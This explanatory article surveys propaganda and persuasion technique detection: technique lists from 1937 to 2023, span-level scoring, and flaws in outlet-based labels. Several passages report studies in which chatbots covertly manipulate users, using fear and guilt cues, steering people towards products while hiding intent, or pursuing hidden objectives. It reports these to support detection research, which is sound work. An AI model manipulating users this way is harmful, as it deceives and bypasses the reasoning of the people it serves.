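# Detecting persuasion and propaganda techniques in text, and what it implies for detecting manipulation by AI assistants

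## What does a persuasion technique detector do?

A persuasion technique detector is a program that marks the places in a text where the writer or speaker uses a named rhetorical or psychological device. Typical devices are loaded language (words chosen for their emotional charge), appeal to fear, and flag-waving (an appeal to national or group feeling). Since 2019, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have built such detectors for news articles, and later for social media posts and memes. Older papers call these devices propaganda techniques, and many newer ones use the term persuasion techniques to mean the same thing.

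### Propaganda, persuasion and manipulation

The word propaganda goes back to 1622, when the Vatican set up a congregation for propagating the Catholic faith. *Propaganda & Persuasion* (Jowett and O'Donnell, 2015) explains that the word lost its neutral sense because the Church's campaign was also directed against Protestantism. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) takes its definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which in 1938 described propaganda as expression or action deliberately designed to influence the opinions or actions of others towards predetermined ends. This definition doesn't require falsehood or harm, so a government campaign that teaches children to cross the road safely can qualify. Disinformation is a narrower term for false information that is intended to harm.

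In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), persuasion covers rational persuasion, manipulation, and acts that mix the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), separates rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they hold up when the listener examines them. Manipulation works covertly or bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

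Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the main proposals and finds problems with each. If manipulation is hidden influence, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because the target can hardly fail to notice them. Defining it as any influence that does not work through reason is too broad, since a graphic warning about smoking may tell smokers nothing new and work on their feelings, yet it is not obviously manipulative. A detector that marked such a warning as an appeal to fear would identify the technique correctly without settling whether the warning was manipulative.

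That gap widens when the list of techniques includes honest ones. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with five large language models and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the replies with a list of 40 techniques. It labeled 7,654 of the 7,657 replies with at least one. The most common technique, in 68.9% of replies, was logical appeal, which few people would want to suppress.

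Whether a text is propaganda depends on what the communicator is trying to achieve, which the text seldom states. In the chapter *How to Analyze Propaganda*, Jowett and O'Donnell set out a ten-step analysis and warn that finding the purpose takes considerable investigation. The 2020 survey by Da San Martino and colleagues explains that a program can find rhetorical techniques in the text itself, but evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as signs that the accounts spreading a message are acting together. *PropaInsight* (2024), a framework for analysing propaganda, describes intent in free text because, the paper argues, fixed labels cannot capture it.

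It is not even clear which intention manipulation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Marcia Baron's view that it is enough to want one's way and be reckless about how one gets it. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty, and arguably manipulates them, without consciously meaning to.

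Techniques are easier for annotators to mark. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) gives annotators a list of eighteen techniques, limited to those that a reader can judge from the article alone.

### A passage with three techniques

Here is an invented news item, with the relevant words in bold.

> Parliament voted 212 to 190 on Tuesday to close the naval yard at Port Ellery. Opposition leader Dana Marsh called the decision a **heartless betrayal** of working people. "**If the yard closes, enemy ships will be in our harbours within a year**," Marsh told supporters outside. The government expects to save 40 million a year. Marsh asked the crowd to sign a petition, adding that **every true patriot would put their name to it**.

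An annotator using the 2019 definitions could mark it as follows.

| Span | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| heartless betrayal | Loaded language | Emotional words where "mistake" would have carried the criticism |
| If the yard closes, enemy ships will be in our harbours within a year | Appeal to fear | Builds support by instilling alarm about the alternative |
| every true patriot would put their name to it | Flag-waving | Uses national feeling to promote an action |

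A span is the exact stretch of characters that contains the technique. All three spans here are Marsh's words, and the reporter may have only meant to report them. Annotators still mark quoted speech. One example in the 2019 corpus is a slogan from a Donald Trump tweet that an article quotes. The label shows that the technique is present, but not who is trying to influence whom.

Researchers define the task at three levels of text. At the document level, the program either judges whether an article is propaganda or lists the techniques that occur anywhere in it. Researchers use the yes-or-no form with QProp, a corpus of 51,294 news articles labeled according to the reputation of each outlet. The experiments in *Unmasking Propaganda* (Creanga, Lihor and Dinu, 2026) use the list form. For the Port Ellery item, the list would have three entries but would not show where in the text each technique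 occurs.

At sentence level, the program decides whether each sentence contains a technique. For the item's five sentences, the right answers are no, yes, yes, no, yes. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) pairs a sentence-level detector for six techniques with a document-level classifier built from QProp.

At span level the program must return the bold stretches of text. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) allow a span to be anything from a single word to a passage of several sentences. In the 2019 news corpus, the average span was 47 characters long and the average sentence 112.5, but loaded language averaged 24 characters and appeal to authority 131. Sentence labels can be derived from span labels, as Piskorski and colleagues do, but span labels can't be derived from sentence labels.

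Finer labels take more work to produce, but readers can check them. A verdict alone on the Port Ellery item gives readers no reason to accept it. If the detector also highlights a phrase and names the technique, they can dispute the label. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights sentences in an online text and shows which of 23 techniques its classifier found in them.

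Span-level detection usually has two steps. SemEval-2020, a public competition in which teams worked on the same news data, treated them as separate tasks. In span identification, the program receives the raw article and returns the stretches of text that use a technique, without naming the technique. A perfect answer for Port Ellery is the three bold phrases. In technique classification, the program receives a phrase such as "heartless betrayal" and names the technique. A program tested only on the second step cannot miss a span or mark the wrong boundaries, because annotators have already marked the spans. Its score is therefore little evidence of how well it would work on an unmarked article.

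### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a detector against the gold labels, which are the final human annotations. Suppose an article has 10 gold spans. The detector flags 8 stretches of text, and 6 of those flags are right. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 6 out of 8, or 75%. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flagged, 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

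F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Papers print this either as 0.67 or as 67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so it is hard to inflate by raising only one. In their 2019 experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues included a dummy program that flags every sentence. It had 100% recall and 23.9% precision. The ordinary average of those two scores is 62, but the program's F1 was 38.6.

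A flag can be partly right, so the 2019 scoring method gives partial credit by counting the characters where a flag overlaps a gold span with the same label. Precision is based on the fraction of each flag's length that overlaps, and recall on the fraction of each gold span's length that overlaps.

Suppose the detector returns two flags for the Port Ellery item. It marks "heartless betrayal of working people" as loaded language, and it marks the exact sentence about enemy ships but wrongly labels it exaggeration. The first flag is 36 characters long and the gold span is 18, so it gets half a point for precision and a full point for recall. The second gets zero for both, and the detector misses the flag-waving span. Precision is 0.5 out of 2, or 25%, recall is 1 out of 3, or 33%, and F1 is 29%. A person reviewing the flags would probably rate the detector higher, and low span-level scores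 should be read with that in mind.

Micro F1 pools the flags for all techniques before scoring them, so common techniques dominate it. Macro F1 averages the separate scores for each technique, so a rare technique counts as much as a common one. The classifier in the browser tool averages 41.8 on micro F1 and 23.7 on macro F1. A gap like this appears when a classifier handles common techniques much better than rare ones.

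There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. The browser tool gives each pairing of sentence and technique a confidence score, and users can move a slider to set the minimum score for highlighting. A higher minimum generally means fewer false alarms and more misses. The best setting depends on who is harmed by each kind of error, which F1 doesn't measure.

### Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models

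Most detectors are one of two kinds of program. The older kind is a fine-tuned version of an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa. An encoder is a neural network that converts each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers that represents it in context. Its developers first train it on large amounts of ordinary text by hiding some of the words and having the network predict them, which is why Creanga and colleagues call such networks masked language models. Researchers then fine-tune it to recognise propaganda by adding a small classification layer on top and continuing the training on labelled examples.

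In the simplest system that Da San Martino and colleagues built in 2019, the added layer labels each token with one of the eighteen techniques or with "none". On the Port Ellery item, a perfect run would label "called" as none and "heartless" and "betrayal" as loaded language, and neighbouring tokens with the same label would form the span. For the sentence-level task, the same encoder produces one set of numbers for the whole sentence, and a smaller layer turns it into a yes or a no.

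A large language model such as GPT-4 or Gemini, by contrast, generates text, so a user gets a classification by asking for one in a prompt. Creanga and colleagues gave each model an article and asked it to list, one per line, which of the 14 techniques in the SemEval-2020 list were present. They did not train the models further or give them labelled examples. Their published prompt does not define the techniques, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about them in training.

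This makes a prompted model quick to set up and easy to adapt to a new list of techniques, but it also makes the results depend on how the request is worded. When Creanga and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to explain each technique it named, recall rose from 71% to 95% and precision fell from 54% to 37% on the same articles. The two kinds of program overlap, since developers can also fine-tune a large language model, as Creanga and colleagues did with GPT-3.5.

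### From news articles to assistants

An assistant here is a chatbot built on a large language model. Developers and auditors want to know when an assistant uses persuasion techniques on its users. According to Akbulut and colleagues, several AI companies now mention manipulation or related concepts in the documents they publish with new models, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

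The DeepMind team used a prompted model to count eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and to guilt, in what Gemini 3 Pro wrote to participants about public policy. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had told the model to use them, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a covert goal. The model was not consistently more successful at changing minds when it used more cues, so a count of cues measures what the model does but is a poor guide to its effect on people.

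Users would probably struggle to count persuasion techniques themselves. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a chatbot that steered people towards particular products, and 22.3% of them reported noticing any bias. That fell to 14.6% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to hide its intent.

Flagging manipulative wording might help users resist it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that highlights such wording in a chatbot's replies and names the tactic. Among 488 participants, those who saw the flags shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's hidden objective than those who did not. However, every participant was talking to a chatbot that had a harmful hidden objective. The experiment is good evidence that warnings help in that situation, but it did not test how false alarms would affect people's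 trust in an honest assistant.

Whether a detector can supply accurate flags depends largely on the examples available to train and test it, and most of those come from news. All three corpora in the 2020 survey by Da San Martino and colleagues consist of news articles. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a shortage of public, human-annotated data on political persuasion and uses news articles and tweets about the war in Ukraine. An assistant's reply differs from both because it answers one person's question, often with advice that the person asked for. To work on such replies, a program trained on sentences like Marsh's would have to pick out an appeal to fear in a chatbot's advice about a mortgage without flagging a plain warning that the borrower could lose the house.

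## Where did the lists of techniques come from, and what do they leave out?

The lists that detectors use today draw on a list that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American educational body, published in November 1937. Clyde Miller, a former newspaper reporter who taught at Columbia University's Teachers College, founded the Institute that year. Its funding came from Edward Filene, a department-store owner who feared that Americans were becoming easy targets for propaganda. The Institute closed in early 1942.

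### The Institute and its seven devices

Schiffrin (2022), in *Fighting Disinformation in the 1930s*, traces Miller's interest in propaganda to the First World War. As a reporter in Cleveland in 1918, Miller pressed for the prosecution of Eugene Debs, a socialist who had spoken against the war, and testified at his trial. Debs received a ten-year sentence. Miller later decided that Debs had been right about the war and appealed to politicians for his release.

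In the first volume of its bulletin, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis (1938) named three ways to deal with propaganda: suppress it, answer it with counter-propaganda, or analyse it. The Institute chose analysis. It considered suppression unconstitutional, and its own charter barred it from engaging in propaganda. It wanted readers to make their own analyses, and gave them seven devices to look for:

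- Name calling: giving an idea a bad label so that people reject it without examining the evidence.
- Glittering generalities: tying an idea to a "virtue word" such as freedom so that people accept it without examining the evidence.
- Transfer: borrowing the prestige of something people revere, such as a flag or a cross.
- Testimonial: having a respected or hated person pronounce something good or bad.
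- Plain folks: presenting the speaker as an ordinary person whose ideas can therefore be trusted.
- Card stacking: selecting facts or falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case.
- Band wagon: urging people to join in because everybody else is doing it.

The article that introduced the devices was unsigned. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, used the Institute's records to show that Miller wrote it, adapting it from lectures he had given at Teachers College. An earlier version had six devices, omitting plain folks and calling transfer "flag waving".

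In 1939 the sociologist Alfred McClung Lee and the anthropologist Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the devices to the radio speeches of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest known for his attacks on the New Deal. Their book for the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, gives readers questions to ask about each device, such as why the person quoted in a testimonial counts as an expert. The Institute also labelled parts of speeches with an icon for each device, much as annotators now label spans of text.

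Teachers took up the devices quickly. Sproule cites an estimate that within a few years a million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach. Students at a Bronx high school wrote a play called "Snow White and the Seven Propaganda Devices".

### Early criticism and the Institute's replies

Specialists were less impressed. Bauer (2024), in *Glittering Generalities*, recounts that in 1937 Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, called the Institute's approach "superficial and unscientific". Bernays didn't think anyone could sift out the propaganda and be left with the truth. Miller replied that nobody knows what absolute truth is. He also defended the Institute's scientific standing by naming the eminent scholars on its board, which Bauer points out was an example of transfer.

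Critics also complained that the devices made people cynical. The devices applied to British propaganda as readily as to German, and by 1940 many American liberals wanted to rouse the public against Hitler. The columnist Max Lerner accused the Institute of turning Americans into a "nation of amateur detectives" who suspected every warning about the Nazis.

According to Sproule, researchers also objected that the categories overlapped too much to be useful for counting devices in texts, and experiments found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes. Smith and colleagues found that flags help people resist a chatbot, but this does not directly contradict the earlier experiments, because those tested whether people who had studied propaganda could resist it unaided.

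The Institute mainly replied that finding a device is only the first step, and that readers then have to set it aside, consider the idea on its merits, and decide whether the propagandist's aim is socially useful. In 1939 Miller argued that analysis could not hurt propaganda for a good cause. To limit cynicism, the Institute also had students examine the influences that had shaped their own opinions.

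This is a reasonable answer to Lerner, although it leaves most of the work to the reader. It does not answer the complaint about overlapping categories, which became more serious when researchers began training computers on such lists.

### From eighteen techniques to twenty-three

When Da San Martino and colleagues compiled their 2019 list, they had several earlier ones to choose from. Miller's had seven techniques, a book by Weston had at least 24, and Wikipedia's had 69. The researchers explain that the totals differ mainly because some authors ignore certain techniques and others define one technique so broadly that it covers several on another list.

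Most of Miller's devices appear in some form among the eighteen techniques of 2019. Name calling and bandwagon are listed under the same names, and testimonial falls under appeal to authority. Glittering generalities has no entry, but loaded language and name calling both include words of praise. Flag-waving covers the patriotic kind of transfer. Plain folks has no counterpart, and the researchers left card stacking out on purpose.

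The following year, *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) cut the list to fourteen techniques for the SemEval competition. It merged straw man and red herring with whataboutism because all three divert attention from the argument. It also merged bandwagon with reductio ad Hitlerum (discrediting an idea by associating it with a hated group), and dropped obfuscation because it did not fit into any other category.

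All these changes were made because some techniques were rare. Straw man, for instance, had only 15 examples in the 2019 corpus. The annotators had already finished working with the longer list before the changes. Merging techniques made the competition more practical but the output less informative. A classifier trained on the fourteen categories gives the same label to "everyone is voting for her" and to a comparison with the Nazis.

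Later competitions used longer lists. Piskorski, Stefanovitch and colleagues (2023) report in *SemEval-2023 Task 3* that the lists had 22 techniques for memes in 2021 and 20 for Arabic tweets in 2022. Their list for news has 23, grouped into six families. The five that were not in the 2019 list are marked as new in this table.

| Family | Technique | What the writer or speaker does |
|---|---|---|
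| Attack on reputation | Name calling or labelling | Attaches a loaded label, usually an insulting one |
| | Guilt by association | Links the target to something the audience detests |
| | Casting doubt | Questions the target's character to weaken its credibility |
| | Appeal to hypocrisy (new) | Accuses the target of hypocrisy or inconsistency |
| | Questioning the reputation (new) | Makes strong negative claims about the target's morals instead of discussing the topic |
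| Justification | Flag-waving | Appeals to a group's pride or to benefits for that group |
| | Appeal to authority | Supports a claim simply by naming an authority as its source |
| | Appeal to popularity | Supports a claim by asserting that everybody agrees with it |
| | Appeal to values (new) | Links an idea to values the audience holds |
| | Appeal to fear or prejudice | Uses the audience's fear or repulsion to promote or reject an idea |
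| Distraction | Straw man | Refutes a false version of the opponent's position |
| | Red herring | Introduces an irrelevant topic |
| | Whataboutism | Charges the opponent with hypocrisy without disproving the argument |
| Simplification | Causal oversimplification | Assumes one cause where there are several |
| | False dilemma or no choice | Presents two options, or only one, where there are more |
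| | Consequential oversimplification (new) | Predicts an improbable chain of consequences from a first event |
| Call | Slogans | Uses a brief and striking phrase |
| | Conversation killer | Uses words that discourage critical thought and discussion |
| | Appeal to time (new) | Argues that the time has come to act |
| Manipulative wording | Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional implications |
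| | Obfuscation, vagueness or confusion | Uses deliberately unclear words |
| | Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem larger or smaller than it is |
| | Repetition | Repeats a phrase in the hope of persuading |

Some of the other names are new names for old techniques. In 2019, guilt by association was called reductio ad Hitlerum, appeal to popularity was called bandwagon, false dilemma was called the black-and-white fallacy, and conversation killer was called the thought-terminating cliché.

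The families group techniques by the part they play in an argument. A justification, for example, is a statement followed by an explanation or appeal that supports it. Piskorski and colleagues do not treat calls or manipulative wording as arguments. A call encourages people to act or think in a certain way, and manipulative wording works through the choice of words.

Techniques still overlap after being grouped into neater families. The 2019 definition of whataboutism covered both changing the subject and accusing an opponent of hypocrisy. Piskorski and colleagues created a separate technique, "appeal to hypocrisy", for the accusation, but their short definition of whataboutism still mentions hypocrisy. Annotators who have only the short definitions could easily confuse the two.

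A longer list can also change which labels the same text gets. In the Port Ellery item, Marsh's warning about enemy ships is an appeal to fear under the 2019 list. Under the 2023 list, an annotator might add consequential oversimplification, since Marsh predicts an unlikely disaster from a single closure.

### The rule that excludes card stacking

Da San Martino and colleagues used two criteria to choose the eighteen techniques. A technique had to occur in journalism, and an annotator had to be able to judge it from the text alone. They excluded card stacking because finding it requires comparing an article with other sources.

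For example, suppose the reporter of the Port Ellery item knew that an official study had put the cost of cleaning up the site at 900 million, but left this out. The sentence about saving 40 million a year would then be misleading, but an annotator would find nothing in its wording to mark.

The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had met the same difficulty in 1937. Its bulletin called card stacking "hardest to detect", either because propagandists do it skilfully or because readers lack the information to expose it.

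Parts of card stacking survive in the modern lists. Miller's broad definition included overemphasis, underemphasis and raising a new issue to hide an embarrassing one. These now appear as exaggeration, minimisation and red herring. But the lists have no label for leaving facts out, or for choosing only the facts that suit one side.

That is a serious gap for detecting manipulation, since a writer can mislead people with calm, accurate sentences. In *The Fine Art of Propaganda*, the Lees accepted that people stack the cards for their own side, as long as others can stack them for the alternatives. They thought it dangerous when an audience hears from only one side. Someone who asks an assistant for advice and looks no further hears only the assistant's side.

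The researchers also apply the rule loosely. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate minimisation with Donald Trump's remark that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". An annotator can't tell that this plays down the risk without knowing something about the risk. They also need to know an opponent's real position to recognise a straw man, and an event's other causes to recognise causal oversimplification. If the article doesn't supply that information, annotators have to rely on what they already know, and some will know more than others.

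### The same devices in honest argument

The main conceptual objection to all these lists is that honest people use the same devices. The Lees conceded this in 1939, writing that the devices had been "used in one form or another by all of us". Their example was a testimonial from a doctor or a minister, which may simply emphasize an accurate idea.

Some of the researchers' own examples support the objection. In 2020 Da San Martino and colleagues illustrated repetition with Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech, and name calling with a headline in which the World Health Organization calls the coronavirus "Public Enemy Number 1". The 2019 paper by Da San Martino and colleagues illustrates bandwagon with a question about voting for Clinton, followed by the answer that 57% say yes. That could be pressure to join the majority or an ordinary report of a poll.

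In their 2020 paper, Da San Martino and colleagues accept that propaganda is deliberate, but they consider the concept too broad for marking individual fragments, so they ask annotators to label techniques and leave intent aside. On this view, the label on King's speech records that he repeats a phrase and isn't a criticism of him.

The reply is a fair description of the task, but the researchers don't follow it consistently. They define obfuscation as the use of "deliberately unclear words", which requires annotators to judge the writer's intent. They also call the marked passages propaganda snippets, so a reader who sees only the output could read a technique label as an accusation. Piskorski and colleagues avoid the word propaganda in the name of their list, but they still classify loaded language as manipulative wording.

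The objection is weaker where a label names a mistake in reasoning. Many of the techniques are also logical fallacies, which are arguments whose reasons do not support their conclusions. Edgar Dale, who sat on the Institute's board, praised Miller in 1937 for reducing complicated fallacies to terms a fourteen-year-old could understand. Piskorski and colleagues cite a corpus of about 1,300 arguments that other researchers labelled with five fallacies, all directly related to propaganda techniques.

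A straw man is a bad argument even if the writer honestly misunderstood the opponent, so an annotator can criticise it without guessing at motives. The distraction and simplification categories consist mostly of fallacies like this. But a writer can use loaded language, slogans and repetition without making an argument. These techniques are also more common than the fallacies, with loaded language alone accounting for about a third of the labels in the 2019 corpus.

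Even a fallacy label can depend on facts outside the text. Suppose an assistant tells a borrower that missing one mortgage payment could lead to penalty fees, then default, and then the loss of the house. This is useful advice if each step is likely, but it fits the definition of consequential oversimplification if the steps are far-fetched. An annotator would need to know the terms of the loan to tell which it is.

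## Can the reputation of a news outlet stand in for labels on its articles?

Early research on propaganda detection mostly classified whole articles and ignored individual techniques. Training such a classifier takes thousands of labelled articles, and paying people to read and judge that many is expensive. Researchers found it cheaper to base the labels on the ratings that media watchdogs give to news outlets.

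### How distant supervision works

This shortcut is a form of distant supervision, which means training on labels that come from something other than a judgement of each text. It has three steps:

1. Take a list of rated outlets. A common choice is Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose volunteers rate the bias and factual accuracy of whole news sources and flag some of them as propagandistic.
2. Download articles from each outlet and give every article the outlet's rating. If the list flags an outlet, all its articles count as propaganda, including the sports results.
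3. Train a document classifier on these articles, and test it on others that were not in the training set.

*DpgMedia2019* (2019), a Dutch dataset of news labelled for partisanship, assumes that partisan publishers put out more partisan articles than other publishers do, so labels based on the publisher should contain more information than noise.

Ratings of news outlets can be fairly consistent. For a competition on detecting extremely one-sided news, Kiesel, Mestre and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 4*, compared Media Bias/Fact Check's list with one by journalists at BuzzFeed News. Each list covered several hundred publishers, and the two differed on only nine. Problems arise when researchers apply an outlet's rating to its individual articles.

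### Two early corpora

*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) used outlet labels from the magazine US News & World Report to sort articles into four classes.

| Class | What the articles do | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Report the news | English Gigaword, an archive of mainstream news |
| Satire | Imitate news, with cues that it is a joke | The Onion, The Borowitz Report, Clickhole |
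| Hoax | Try to convince readers of a paranoid story | American News, DC Gazette |
| Propaganda | Mislead readers into believing a political or social agenda | The Natural News, Activist Report |

They trained a maximum entropy classifier, a simple model that gives each word or short phrase a weight for each class and turns the totals into probabilities. It reached an F1 of 91 on new articles from outlets it had trained on, and 65 on articles from other outlets. Random guessing scored 26.

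All the training examples of propaganda came from Activist Report, and all the satire came from The Onion. With so few sources, the classifier could not learn from the training data whether a feature was typical of propaganda or satire in general, or only of the one outlet.

Some of the words the classifier relied on to identify propaganda, such as "truth" and "freedom", are plausible signs. Another was "youtube", which Rashkin and colleagues took to mean that such outlets often use video clips as sources. But when Barrón-Cedeño, Jaradat and colleagues (2019) examined the corpus in *Proppy*, they found and removed 410 propaganda entries that contained the title of a YouTube video but no article. The classifier may therefore have learned to associate "youtube" with propaganda because of how the articles were downloaded.

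Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues built a larger corpus, QProp, that records which outlet published each article. It has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged ten of the outlets as propagandistic, and the 5,737 articles from those ten make up the propaganda class. The other 94 outlets range politically from left to right.

The team's system, Proppy, also uses a maximum entropy classifier, but in addition to words, it measures vocabulary and tone and counts three-character sequences, which capture punctuation and word endings. The best combination of features reached an F1 of 82.9, compared with 75.6 for words and short phrases alone. In this test, both the training set and the test set included articles from every outlet.

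### Articles that do not match their outlet

Outlet labels can be wrong in both directions. Da San Martino and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that propagandistic outlets also publish objective articles, sometimes to gain credibility, and that respected outlets occasionally publish propaganda. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Daily Mail, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low for factual reporting. The article accurately reports that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen, and it closely resembles what the BBC published that day. A dataset that applies outlet labels to articles still marks it as unreliable.

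If an outlet prints plain news to make its propaganda more believable, that news arguably serves the same end, so labeling it propaganda based on its source could fit the definition of the term. But a text classifier couldn't detect that purpose from the report's wording.

How often an outlet's label is wrong for its articles depends on what the label describes. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) uses 34,737 articles from AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of both outlets and individual articles. Only 3.1% of the articles had a different leaning from their outlet. A newspaper's use of propaganda probably varies more from article to article than its politics does. The 3.1% may also be too low even for politics, because AllSides selects articles to represent each side of a topic and so may favour typical ones.

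The evidence on propaganda labels is worse. Annotators for *When Agents Persuade* read 500 randomly chosen QProp articles and agreed that 135 were propaganda, compared with about 56 expected from the outlet labels.

### Recognising the outlet instead of the propaganda

Labelling articles by outlet gives some of them the wrong label, and it also lets a classifier score well without learning to detect propaganda. Every outlet has its own usual topics, house style and stock phrases, which the classifier can use to identify the outlet and predict its label. The standard test won't reveal this, because the test articles come from the same outlets as the training articles.

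The remedy is to test on outlets that were absent from training. This table compares the two kinds of test.

| Study and task | Features or model | Score on outlets seen in training | Score on unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, four classes | Words and phrases | F1 91 | F1 65 |
| Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, propaganda or not, Rashkin corpus | Character sequences | F1 96.2 | F1 52.5 |
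| Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, propaganda or not, QProp | Words and phrases | F1 75.6 | F1 44.8 |
| Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, propaganda or not, QProp | Character sequences | F1 82.1 | F1 64.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues, reliable or unreliable news | RoBERTa | Accuracy 96.9% | Accuracy 80.4% |

The QProp rows exaggerate the effect somewhat. To keep the training and test outlets separate, the researchers had to divide the corpus in half, so the classifier tested on unseen outlets was trained on fewer articles and on only five propagandistic outlets. It still learned something, since flagging every article in that test would give an F1 of about 20.

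Training on a wider range of outlets seems to help. With one propagandistic outlet in the training set, a classifier using character sequences averaged an F1 of 35 on unseen outlets. With five, it reached 64.5. Each added outlet also brought more articles, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues conclude that style matters more than topic for detecting propaganda and that features based on style and readability always outperform words, but their results are more mixed. Character sequences did better than words on unseen QProp outlets, but words scored higher in the four-class task on the Rashkin corpus, 69.2 to 64.0. Character sequences are also a standard tool for identifying the author of an anonymous text, so they are likely to be good at identifying outlets too, which would explain the fall from 96.2 to 52.5 in the table.

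Zhou and colleagues tested the shortcut more directly by taking a large news dataset with outlet labels from Media Bias/Fact Check and randomly shuffling the labels among the outlets. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with reliability, so a classifier could predict them only by recognising each outlet and memorising its label. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%, compared with 96.9% on the real labels.

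This proves that the model can get a near-perfect score without learning anything about reliability. It may still learn something about reliability when the labels are real, since its average accuracy of 80.4% on unseen outlets is well above the 50% expected from guessing. But accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across the five ways Zhou and colleagues divided the outlets between training and testing. The model did best on outlets that resembled ones with the same label in the training set. A new propaganda site with an unfamiliar style could therefore be much harder to catch than the average suggests.

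Developers can try to train a model not to use the outlet as a shortcut. Baly and colleagues, who were predicting political leaning, first deleted the names of authors and outlets from the articles. They then added a second classifier that guesses the outlet, and trained the main model to make those guesses fail. In another method, they trained the model on sets of three articles, so that it would treat two with the same leaning from different outlets as more alike than two with different leanings from the same outlet. They report that these methods considerably improved results on outlets the model had not seen in training.

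### Noisy labels in training and in testing

Da San Martino and colleagues accept that outlet labels can be useful for training a classifier, but argue that they cannot test one fairly. The first claim is reasonable because a classifier can tolerate many wrong labels if the errors are random and so largely cancel out.

Outlet labels produce systematic errors. Every plain report from a propagandistic outlet is wrongly labelled as propaganda, and these reports often share a house style, so adding more articles from that outlet only reinforces the mistake. Outlet labels are therefore easier to defend in a corpus with hundreds of outlets than in one with two.

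Outlet labels used for testing can make a worse program score higher than a better one. Suppose a flagged outlet has 100 articles in the test set, of which 60 are propaganda and 40 are plain news. A perfect detector would flag only the 60, but the test would count the other 40 as misses because they carry the outlet's label, so the detector's recall on these articles would be 60%. A program that only recognised the outlet would flag all 100 and have a recall of 100%.

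The competition that Kiesel and colleagues ran in 2019 shows how little a huge set of outlet labels can add. Teams received 750,000 articles labelled by publisher and 645 labelled by hand. The final ranking used another 628 hand-labelled articles, from publishers with no articles among the 645. The winning team trained on the small set and reached 82.2% accuracy, after failing to find a way to benefit from the large one. *Embedding-Based Approaches to Hyperpartisan News Detection* (2025) describes a later attempt that also left out the large set because it was noisy. Other teams in the competition did get some use out of the large set. The third-place team extracted features from it, and some teams used it after removing articles whose labels conflicted with the predictions of a model trained on the hand-labelled set.

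Maarouf, Bär and colleagues (2023), in *HQP*, found a larger gap on social media. They had people label 30,000 posts about the war in Ukraine and compared classifiers trained on different kinds of label. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random propaganda post above a random harmless one, which is 50% for guessing. A model trained on an older dataset that labeled each post by its source scored between 47% and 49%. Training on the human labels raised this to 92%.

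Some of that gap must come from the older dataset's different posts. To remove this difference, Maarouf and colleagues also trained a classifier on their own posts, labelling each one automatically by whether they had found it through replies accusing it of propaganda. These labels matched the human ones for only 41% of posts, and the AUC was about 57%. The labels relied on other users' accusations rather than an outlet's reputation, so the result is a reason for caution about unchecked labels in general. The 92% also needs some caution, because annotators were instructed to count pro-Russian slogans as propaganda, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising which side a post supports.

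### What an F1 of 98 measures

The document classifier in *When Agents Persuade* has an F1 of 98, far above Proppy's 83. Part of the gain may be real, since the classifier uses a stronger model and human-checked labels. But the mix of articles it was scored on makes the task much easier than it looks.

The researchers combined two corpora to get 485 propaganda articles and 359 non-propaganda articles. The 2019 news corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues supplied 350 of the propaganda articles but only 13 of the non-propaganda ones. The other 346 non-propaganda articles came from QProp. A program that classified articles using only their source corpus, labelling everything from the 2019 corpus as propaganda, would have an F1 of about 83 on this mix.

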